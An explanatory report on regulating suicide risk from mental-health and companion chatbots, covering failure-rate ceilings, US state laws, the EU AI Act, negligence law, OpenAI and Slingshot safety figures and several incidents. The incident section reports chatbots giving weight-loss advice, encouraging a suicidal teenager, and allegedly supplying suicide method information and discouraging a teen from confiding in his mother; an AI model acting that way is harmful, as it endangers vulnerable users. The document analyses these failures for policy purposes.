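No regulator appears to have set a numerical limit on deaths from mental-health chatbots. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds for harms such as toxicity and deception, which are somewhat closer to everyday use. Capability thresholds would help little here. A more capable model is more dangerous as a hacking tool, but a chatbot may overlook a suicidal user because it isn't capable enough.

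### From a limit on deaths to a failure rate

The permitted failure rate follows from the expected-harm relation. If *h* is the chance that a failure causes a death, a chatbot that fails in a share *f* of a user's *k* risky exchanges a year adds about *k* × *f* × *h* to that user's yearly risk of death. If the regulator tolerates an added risk of *L*, the highest permitted failure rate is

*f* = *L* / (*k* × *h*)

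The inputs in this table are invented, and each user has ten risky exchanges a year.

| Tolerable added risk per user at risk per year (*L*) | Chance that a failure causes a death (*h*) | Permitted failure rate per risky exchange (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

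A regulator that copied HSE would set boundaries for both values of *L*. If one failure in 10,000 causes a death, a failure rate above 10% is unacceptable and one below 0.1% is broadly acceptable. Between those rates, the company must do everything reasonably practicable to reduce failures. If one failure in 1,000 causes a death, the boundaries fall to 1% and 0.01%. A chatbot that fails in 2% of risky exchanges would then be tolerable in the first case and unacceptable in the second.

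The result therefore depends on *h*, which nobody knows. Unlike *L*, which is a political choice open to debate, *h* is a fact about the world, and a tenfold error in estimating it produces a tenfold error in the permitted failure rate. If only one failure in 100,000 caused a death, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow the chatbot to fail every time.

Death records would not necessarily help. In the invented country, the chatbot fails 1,000 times a year among 10,000 users at risk. Suppose 20 of these users die by suicide each year. If failures caused all 20 deaths, *h* would be 1 in 50, but it could be any lower value. At 1 in 1,000, failures would cause one of the deaths each year, and at 1 in 10,000 they would cause one every ten years. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total up or down by four or five, so the regulator could not detect either effect, even though its decision to allow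 or ban the chatbot would depend on the difference between them.

Gasiola and colleagues describe how companies could exploit such uncertainty, a practice they call "risk hacking". A cautious analyst uses the upper end of the plausible range for a probability, but a company that wants lighter rules can use the lower end. A company that has never looked for deaths might even estimate *h* at zero because it has observed none, and then no failure rate would be too high.

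Assuming the worst does not work well either. When a likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE assumes the harmful event will happen and focuses on its consequences. If every failure caused a death, even the looser limit would permit only one failure in 100,000 risky exchanges. Human crisis workers would fall far short of that standard.

It is also hard to say where an existing product would stand. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which reports the review of Ash's conversations, clinicians also read a random sample of 600. From this sample, the researchers estimated with 95% confidence that at most 0.50% of all conversations contained a missed risk. That would allow up to 100 misses in 20,000 conversations, whereas the review found three. If there were 100, Ash would have failed in about 16% of high-risk conversations, rather than the 0.56% that the known cases suggest. On these figures, Ash would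 exceed the table's limits of 0.01% and 0.1%, but it could be above or below the limits of 1% and 10%, even if *h* were known.

### Why set a ceiling anyway

Whenever a company releases a chatbot, it is usually the company that decides how much risk is tolerable, and it rarely states the figure. A published ceiling would let people, including those who might die, argue about the number. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit before the results come in makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

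A ceiling would also make products easier to compare. If two companies had to use the same definitions and the same assumed value of *h*, the safer chatbot would have the lower calculated risk, even if both figures were too high or too low. The regulator could also add up the risks from all chatbots, which is important because a person may use several.

The regulator would have to enforce a limit on the failure rate, since it could not observe the deaths directly. HSE took a similar approach to chemicals. It often could not work out the probability that a given exposure would make a worker ill, so it limited the concentration of the substance in the air. For some of the most dangerous substances, which had no known safe level, employers had to stay below a maximum and then reduce exposure further where reasonably practicable. A regulator could treat a chatbot's failures like exposure to a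 chemical. It would publish a cautious assumption about *h*, set a maximum failure rate, and revise it as evidence arrived.

Companies could choose how to meet the limit, for example by retraining the model, improving the scanner or adding human reviewers. But they would have a reason to underestimate their failure rates. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may need to make their own estimates to check compliance, which would require expertise and access to companies' data.

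### False precision and other causes of suicide

A limit of 0.1% looks scientific even if the regulator guessed one of the numbers behind it. Industrial safety engineers have similar complaints about HSE's figures. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses such targets, and HSE itself warns that numerical estimates can mislead when people rely on them alone. The danger may be greater with AI because society has not agreed on a tolerable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this lack of agreement has let developers use the language of safety engineering to make unverifiable claims that provide only "a veneer of safety".

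A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the range of failure rates that follows from the plausible values of *h*. But that range might run from 0.01% to 10%, and the company and its critics would then argue for opposite ends.

Suicide also has many causes, so researchers can rarely say that a particular person would have lived if the chatbot had answered better. A ceiling is still possible in principle. Lung cancer has many causes too, yet researchers have used data on exposure and deaths to estimate how one form of asbestos raises the risk of dying from the disease. They would need comparable data on chatbot users.

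They would also have to agree on a baseline, because a chatbot might look harmless next to its competitors if they all fail in the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that when each developer measures added risk against the latest products, total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

The choice of baseline matters most if the chatbot also saves lives. Suppose its failures add 2 in 10,000 to a user's yearly risk of death, but its good conversations reduce that risk by 5 in 10,000. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on harm from failures would ban the chatbot, even though users at risk are safer with it. A ceiling on the net change in risk would allow it, but the regulator would then have to estimate both lives saved and lives lost. The net ceiling seems more humane when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit, but it is much harder to defend when the chatbot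 saves adults and endangers children.

### A licence to stop improving

A company that is allowed a failure rate of 1% may have little reason to aim for 0.1%. HSE's scheme partly avoids this problem, because companies below the ceiling still have a duty to reduce risk. If a cheap update would halve a chatbot's failures, the company would have to make it.

HSE says, however, that ALARP does not require companies to raise their standards continually, install the best available controls or bring all old equipment up to modern standards. A company that has voluntarily exceeded good practice may even go back to the accepted minimum.

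These allowances make sense for a chemical plant, where replacing a reactor can cost millions of pounds. They suit software less well, because a developer can give every user a safer model at once. The burden of a safety update would less often be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, unless the update also made the chatbot refuse harmless requests or abandon people in distress. A regulator could also lower the ceiling on a fixed schedule, but it would have to check whether fewer failures were leading to fewer deaths.

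## The view that companies should owe duties, not meet a number

Nobody knows how often a chatbot failure leads to a death, so a ceiling on deaths cannot be turned into a reliable limit on failures. Some people would therefore keep numerical limits out of the law and instead require companies to install safeguards, tell users that they are talking to a machine, watch for failures and fix the ones they find. If someone is hurt anyway, a court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Most US state laws on companion chatbots roughly follow this pattern.

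One argument for duties over a number is that failure rates change too quickly to write into a statute. A developer may replace a model several times a year, while a legislature can take years to amend a threshold. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can truly assure the safety of such a product because its possible outputs may be infinite. That seems too strong, since a sample can give a decent estimate of an average failure rate however many outputs are possible. But the sample has to resemble real use, which keeps changing.

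Supporters can also point to how the law treats professionals. When a psychiatrist's patient dies by suicide, the court asks whether a competent psychiatrist would have acted differently, and no statute sets a permitted number of suicides. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that clinicians, unlike AI systems, accept a duty of care with enforceable legal limits. The company that sells a chatbot can owe a duty even though the chatbot itself can't.

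People also disagree about what counts as a failure. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, AI companies have no common position on what an appropriate response to a crisis is, or when to bring in a human. A 1% limit on failures means little until somebody settles these questions. A duty of reasonable care can apply in the meantime, but judges and juries will have to answer the same questions case by case.

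### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. A chatbot counts as a companion if it gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several interactions and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law exempts customer-service bots, some workplace tools, video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health, and simple voice assistants. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that a definition based on capability may cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose is not companionship. ChatGPT probably meets the law's definition.

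Under the law's central duty, a company may not let its chatbot talk to users of any age unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol. The company must also measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", which the law does not define. The law sets no minimum sensitivity, so a lawful protocol could use a scanner that catches 85% of risky conversations or one that catches 40%. A single miss may not be a violation, since the duty is to maintain the protocol.

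When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. A company that never asks users' ages may therefore owe these duties to very few minors.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. They must say how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal ideation. The office will post the data online.

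Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum matters mainly for people whose injury would be hard to value. The law also leaves every other legal duty in place, so a company that complies with it can still lose a negligence case.

### Adam's Law and the other states

California has already replaced part of SB 243 with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The new law is known as Adam's Law, after a Californian teenager who died by suicide. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or protect every user as if they were a child, so they can no longer avoid the duties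 by not asking users' ages.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot to children. The company must then "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. If it determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Unless a parent changes the settings, children may use the chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to treat children's mental health, unless FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device for that purpose.

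Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, but the deletion of SB 243's rules for known minors is not delayed. The three-hour reminders therefore appear to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new protections start.

New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Its main duty is for companies to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not explain what is reasonable beyond referring people to crisis services. Companies must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from violators, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State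 AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

Utah's HB 452 of 2025 requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information. A company can gain a defence against some legal claims by filing a safety policy with the state and following it. The policy must describe tests that ensure the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The law therefore uses the human benchmark again, but gives no figure for how much risk therapy poses.

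Washington and Oregon passed laws in early 2026. Washington's covers eating disorders as well as suicide, and requires hourly reminders for minors. Oregon's requires clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does for someone who remains suicidal after a referral, a situation that the other protocol laws mostly do not address. But Oregon's law covers only systems that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotions, so it may exclude many general assistants. Idaho and Nebraska have also enacted laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

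| Law | In force | Required quality of safeguards | What the company must count | Who can take it to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | For the defence, no more risk than licensed therapy | Nothing | The state |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | "Reasonable efforts" | Nothing | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | "Evidence-based" measurement of suicidal ideation | Crisis referrals | Injured people |
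| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | "Reasonable methods" | Crisis referrals | Injured people, attorney general |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | "Evidence-based" detection, clinical best practices | Crisis referrals | Injured people |
| California Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Measures that "reasonably mitigate" identified risks | Nothing | Public prosecutors, injured children |

None of these laws sets a permitted failure rate. The numbers in them specify hours between reminders, limits on children's time and sums of money. Several of the laws rely on private lawsuits for enforcement. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) identifies this as a trend, whereas earlier AI laws mostly left enforcement to attorneys general. The meaning of "reasonable" will therefore depend largely on the cases that injured people bring.

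### "Acceptable" risk in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the company behind a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must also control the risks it cannot eliminate and give the system's professional users the information they need. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

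The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. The company makes the first judgement, and an outside assessor may challenge it. However, Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires a number but lets the company choose it. For example, a developer might commit to missing no more than 1% of suicidal disclosures in a given test, and would have to explain why 1% was appropriate. The company must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

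Article 9 covers few of the chatbots that vulnerable people use. A therapy chatbot is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, as the FDA's hypothetical depression chatbot would be in Europe. Article 9's duties were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027. General assistants and companions are usually exempt because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, exam grading and sorting emergency calls by urgency, but not friendship or emotional support.

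Other parts of the Act still apply to these products. Companies must tell users they are talking to AI, and they may not exploit weaknesses due to age or disability in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess "systemic" risks. None of these rules requires a company to judge whether its chatbot's residual risk to suicidal users is acceptable.

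### What a court does with a failure rate

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand described reasonable care with a formula that American law students still learn. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the injury and *L* its size.

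If one failure in 1,000 leads to serious harm, the invented chatbot seriously harms one person a year. A scanner that prevented 85% of such harms would prevent an average of 0.85 a year. If a court valued each serious harm at $5 million, the scanner would be worth $4.25 million a year, and a company that refused to spend $1 million on it would look careless. For a chatbot that failed in 0.02% of risky exchanges, a hundredth as often, the same scanner would be worth only $42,500 a year, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

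The failure rate is therefore evidence about whether the company should have done more. A company with a 2% failure rate can be negligent if it could easily have lowered it, but the same rate can be defensible if the only remedy would make the chatbot useless to everyone else. False alarms count as part of a remedy's burden, which is weighed against the harm the remedy would prevent. Juries rarely do this calculation, and they would have to guess how likely a failure is to lead to harm, as a regulator would.

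A company is not necessarily excused because its competitors fail just as often. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Most tugs had no reliable radio, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry may be less careful than it should be.

Product liability depends more on the chatbot's design than on the company's conduct. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and in many US states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Comparing failure rates is much stronger evidence here than an absolute rate such as 2%. If a company's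 previous model, or a rival's, fails half as often without refusing more harmless requests, a safer design was probably feasible.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product" under US law. An EU directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The injured person must also prove causation. With some exceptions, many American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act, so that a careless defendant is not legally the cause of the death. A family needs the transcripts too, and may not know they exist, since most of the young chatbot users in the American survey had told nobody. Courts will therefore see only some of the worst failures, usually years after the company has replaced the model.

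Lawsuits can also discourage measurement. A company that finds a 2% failure rate and launches anyway has created evidence that it knew of the danger. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI companies share with one another about suicide prevention. A court can treat a failure to test as careless in itself, but a company may still prefer a vague test to a precise one. Legislators therefore have a good reason to specify what companies must measure.

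### Continuous assurance

Under continuous assurance, a company keeps showing that its system is safe after release, as the model and its users change. It monitors live conversations, collects incident reports and submits to outside audits. It also decides in advance what would make it withdraw a model or restore an earlier version. The FDA has been considering a similar approach, in which it would accept less certainty before a product is sold in return for monitoring afterwards.

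A withdrawal trigger is easy to set when the aim is to catch a faulty update. Suppose clinicians grade 1,000 risky exchanges a month from a chatbot that normally fails in 2% of them. They would expect 20 failures. If the company restored the previous version whenever the count reached 34, chance alone would make it do so less than once in 30 years. If an update doubled the failure rate, the count would reach 34 in the first month about 85% of the time.

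This trigger would never catch a chatbot that had always failed in 10% of risky exchanges, because the company would have set the trigger around that rate. To catch such a chatbot, somebody has to decide that 10% is too high, so a legislator who wanted to avoid thresholds still has to choose one.

Adam's Law includes several parts of continuous assurance but no trigger of this kind. Companies must let outsiders report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a complaints channel for the public by 2028. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The company does not have to report the case to the state, whereas 988 centres must report such deaths to their network.

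Outside auditors will examine existing chatbots by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. A company needs an earlier audit if its own risk assessment shows that a major update would increase the danger to children. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", while the public gets a high-level summary. Until 2032, the audit rules exempt companies with yearly revenue under $500 million, which probably includes most makers of companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists no such exemption in its summary of an earlier draft. A group representing start-ups had complained of disproportionate costs.

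### Compliance on paper

A company could meet most of these duties while its chatbot kept failing people. It could publish a protocol, send the reminders, file the reports and pass the audit, since the auditor must describe whether it has "established and adhered to policies and practices". The auditor must also document how the company tested its safeguards, so the audit might reveal a very weak scanner, but the law does not require the scanner to pass the test. CalMatters (2026) describes a stricter draft of Adam's Law, which required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of serious harm to minors. The legislature removed that duty, which would have let a court fault a company for the outcome however good its paperwork was.

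A more basic defect of SB 243's reports is that their referral counts mix correct referrals with false alarms and leave out misses. Suppose two chatbots each receive 10,000 suicidal disclosures a year. The first makes a referral in 9,000 of these cases and never raises a false alarm. The second makes a referral in 5,000 of them, and also in 15,000 conversations with people who aren't at risk. The second company will report 20,000 referrals and the first 9,000, although the second chatbot missed five times as many people. The counts also have no denominator, so a rise could simply mean that the chatbot has more users.

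California considered requiring better numbers. Under a July 2025 draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, companies would have reported how often suicidal ideation arose and undergone regular outside audits. They would also have counted the times the *chatbot* brought up suicide, which is closer to a count of failures. The enacted law requires neither that count nor the audits. It allows the annual report to include "only the information listed", so a company that wanted to disclose its misses would have to do so elsewhere.

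A company can't directly count the risky conversations its scanner misses, but it can estimate the number by having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, much as clinicians did for the therapy chatbot Ash. The law could then require the company to report the estimate, its margin of error and the number of risky conversations.

Supporters of duties reply that regulators need reporting before they can set a threshold. Regulators have little idea how often suicidal users talk to chatbots, and companies that must run a protocol will at least start keeping records. The conversations that Adam's Law preserves after a death could eventually help researchers estimate how often failures lead to harm, an estimate that proposals for a fixed ceiling now lack. Supporters argue that a legislature would be guessing if it set a number now but could base one on evidence in a few years.

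This is a good argument for reporting, but the existing reports would not supply that evidence. The June 2026 draft of Adam's Law would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final version does not. American rules on self-driving cars have had a similar gap. Since 2021 the federal road-safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles driven, so its reports alone do not give a crash rate. Researchers could calculate one for Waymo because the company published its mileage. Chatbot companies have less reason to publish their misses, because plaintiffs could use them as evidence.

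Congress addressed a similar fear among hospitals in 2005 by making much of what they send to patient-safety organisations confidential and largely unusable in lawsuits. Legislators could protect a chatbot company's estimates of its misses in the same way, while leaving the transcripts available to injured users and their families.

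## How often deployed chatbots fail in use

State laws on companion chatbots do not require companies to report their misses, so outsiders know about failures in live use mainly from figures that OpenAI and Slingshot chose to publish, and from a few deaths and complaints that reached the press or the courts.

### What OpenAI has published

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In September 2026, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The last column below applies the 2025 shares to that number.

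| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, because some people show more than one sign, and the shares may not have held for a year. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. Signs this rare are also hard to count. If a detector finds every suicidal user but wrongly flags one other user in 1,000, a true share of 0.05% will look like 0.15%. But the 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so it misses many people who merely hint. The 1.8 million is probably best taken as a rough indication that the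 number is large.

OpenAI released these estimates with test results for an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It used an LLM to score how often responses from the updated model and the August version complied with OpenAI's own rules, in more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately compared the updated model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

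| Subject | Compliance on hard tests, before and after | Fall in non-compliant responses in live traffic | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | about 80% | 42% |

Every comparison shows an improvement, but the sizes differ a lot. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell by 89% on the hard tests, from 73% to 8%, and by 65% in live traffic. Part of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI chose the test cases. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. A model will score badly on a collection of its own failures, and its successor will tend to score better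 on them even if it is no better overall.

In one of the addendum's narrower tests, on self-harm instructions, 19.5% of the August model's responses contained material that OpenAI forbids, compared with 11% after the update. This test also used deliberately difficult cases.

The clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If two clinicians disagree about a quarter of responses and one is always the stricter, the failure rates they report for the same chatbot will differ by 25 percentage points. If a regulator set a limit of 1% or even 10%, a chatbot could then pass or fail depending on who graded it.

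### Why the test failure rate does not apply to live use

OpenAI selected the cases in the suicide and self-harm test because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it stated that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Multiplying the 9% of responses that broke the rules on that test by the 1.8 million people, which gives 162,000, is therefore not a valid estimate of how many suicidal people ChatGPT fails each week. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) also treated the 9% as a rate in ordinary use when it reported that ChatGPT does not direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% also covers every kind of non-compliance, not only missing crisis referrals.

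The failure rate per response in live use is probably well below 9%, although the rate per user at risk could be much higher. OpenAI could presumably narrow the uncertainty, since it estimated the change in live traffic, but it published only the relative change, a 65% reduction. A fall from 10% of responses to 3.5% would fit that figure, and so would a fall from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.8 million people had one risky exchange a week, a 3.5% rate would mean 63,000 failures a week, and a 0.035% rate would mean 630.

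OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) has the same gap in its results. It deals with danger that becomes clear only gradually, as when someone expresses despair in one conversation and makes an innocent-looking request in another. A separate model now writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. Safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% in tests that ran across several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

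If these are relative improvements, ChatGPT had failed in at least a third of the long test conversations before the change, because a success rate that rose by half without exceeding 100% must have started at 67% or lower. By the same reasoning, it had failed in at least 28% of the tests that ran across conversations. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on a different set of difficult long conversations. Both results can be correct, because the company designed the later tests around risk that builds up slowly.

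The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could carry a misunderstanding from one conversation into the next, although OpenAI found no loss of quality in ordinary chats. New York's new law may restrict such notes for minors, because it limits the use of health information from earlier sessions.

Independent testing supports the claim that models have improved. Transluce, a non-profit research group, tested 77 versions of AI models dating from May 2024 to July 2026 in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations, which made the simulations more realistic, but the results do not measure how often models fail in live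 use.

### The audit of Ash

Slingshot, unlike OpenAI, has published a count of misses in real conversations. Its audit of the therapy chatbot Ash, *Beyond Simulations*, appeared in January 2026. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and the others are at Northwestern University and New York University.

Ash has two safeguards. Slingshot trained the conversational model to detect signs of suicide and self-harm and to give crisis referrals. Separate software scans the user's messages without seeing Ash's replies. A fast filter first picks out anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then removes false alarms. If the software confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

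The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. An LLM judge read every conversation four times. The researchers marked a September conversation as possibly risky if the judge flagged it at least once, but a December conversation only if the judge flagged it at least three times. Two clinical psychologists then read the marked conversations that the scanning software had not caught, and a third settled their disagreements.

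| Step | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge marked as possibly risky | 576 | 224 |
| Software had already caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis referral | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists found no missed suicide cases. The three misses, or 0.38% of the 800 marked conversations, all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. One user's final message contained an abbreviation that could have meant self-harm, but nothing else in the conversation suggested it. Another user promised Ash that they would contact somebody, but Ash didn't give them a hotline number until two sessions later. A third user had an urge to self-harm, which passed while they were talking to Ash, and they left a grateful comment afterwards. That user had received crisis resources a week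 earlier and received them again three days later. The researchers regard all three as edge cases, which seems reasonable, although Slingshot's employees have an obvious interest in describing them that way.

The absence of misses in December does not necessarily mean Ash had improved. A judge might flag a problem such as an ambiguous abbreviation in one reading out of four. Under the December rule, no psychologist would have seen that conversation.

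A larger limitation is that the audit counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources from either the banner or Ash itself. The psychologists did not read the 456 conversations in which the software had already detected the risk, so Ash could have given a cold or even dangerous reply in one of them and it would still have counted as a success because the banner appeared. The psychologists agreed on 97% of the cases they did read, far more often than OpenAI's clinicians did. The narrow definition of success probably helps explain this, because it is much easier to judge whether a chatbot gave a hotline number than whether it gave a good answer.

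The judge, which the researchers had calibrated against psychologists' ratings, may also have missed risky conversations. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Ash recognised the code but the scanning software did not, and a judge could miss something similar. The researchers therefore call 0.38% a lower bound, and the later random sample of 600 conversations did not rule out a much higher rate. Users who hide their distress from everyone may also be less willing to share their data, and the researchers caution that the results could differ for people with acute psychosis or those who have just left psychiatric care.

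#### Ash on test prompts

The researchers also tested Ash's conversational model, without the scanning software, on four published sets of prompts, repeating each prompt 100 times. One set contains requests for help with self-harm, eating disorders or drug use, each followed by the same request with a harmless-sounding excuse.

| Subject of the prompt | Ash, harmful responses | Ash, with the excuse | GPT-5.2, harmful responses |
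|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 10% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 54% |
| Substance use | 9.9% | 8.8% | 45% |

On two other sets, both Ash and OpenAI's models responded safely at least about 99% of the time. On the fourth, Ash directly answered 11% of questions about suicide. Some of those questions were harmless and Ash avoided most of the harmless ones too, so the 11% is not a failure rate. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 directly, without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT, so its results do not give ChatGPT's failure rate either.

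The researchers emphasise that Ash failed far more often on test prompts than in real use. This is partly because the 0.015% rate for real use is calculated over all 20,000 conversations, whereas nearly every prompt in the table is risky. Among the marked conversations, Ash's failure rate was 0.38%, almost the same as its 0.4% on plain prompts about suicide and self-harm, although the audit counted missing referrals and the test counted harmful answers.

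The scanning software also accounts for part of the difference. In the 80 confirmed cases that the software had missed, Ash's conversational model failed three times, or 3.75%, well within the range of its test results. The low overall rate therefore depends on a second safeguard. ChatGPT also has software that blocks dangerous responses, but OpenAI concedes in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some got through because the software underestimated how serious they were.

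### Four incidents

#### Tessa

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, was about to close its helpline but keep offering Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and reported that it gave her weight-loss advice. A psychologist who tested the chatbot received similar advice, and the charity took Tessa offline.

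It is well established that Tessa gave dangerous advice, but nobody has shown that the advice injured anyone. Researchers wrote Tessa's original answers in advance, and a randomised trial with about 700 women found that this version reduced their worries about weight and shape. Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, later added generative AI, which the charity said it had not authorised. The trial therefore tested a different product from the one Maxwell used.

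#### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI personas. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the app had made him dependent on it and failed to protect him when he disclosed suicidal thoughts. The complaint quotes a final exchange in which he spoke of coming home to a persona, which encouraged him to do so. That exchange didn't mention suicide, so software that looks for explicit signs could easily have missed the danger.

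IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Is Not A Therapist'* reports that a federal judge let a mother's lawsuit over her son's death proceed despite the chatbot companies' free-speech arguments. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in late 2025 and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says users' data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of under-18s. This exclusion protects children's privacy, but unless someone preserves the records, researchers may never learn how often the platform's personas failed children.

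#### Adam Raine

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

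Both accounts of the conversations could be true. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm. If so, the software detected the danger, and OpenAI failed in how it responded to the warnings.

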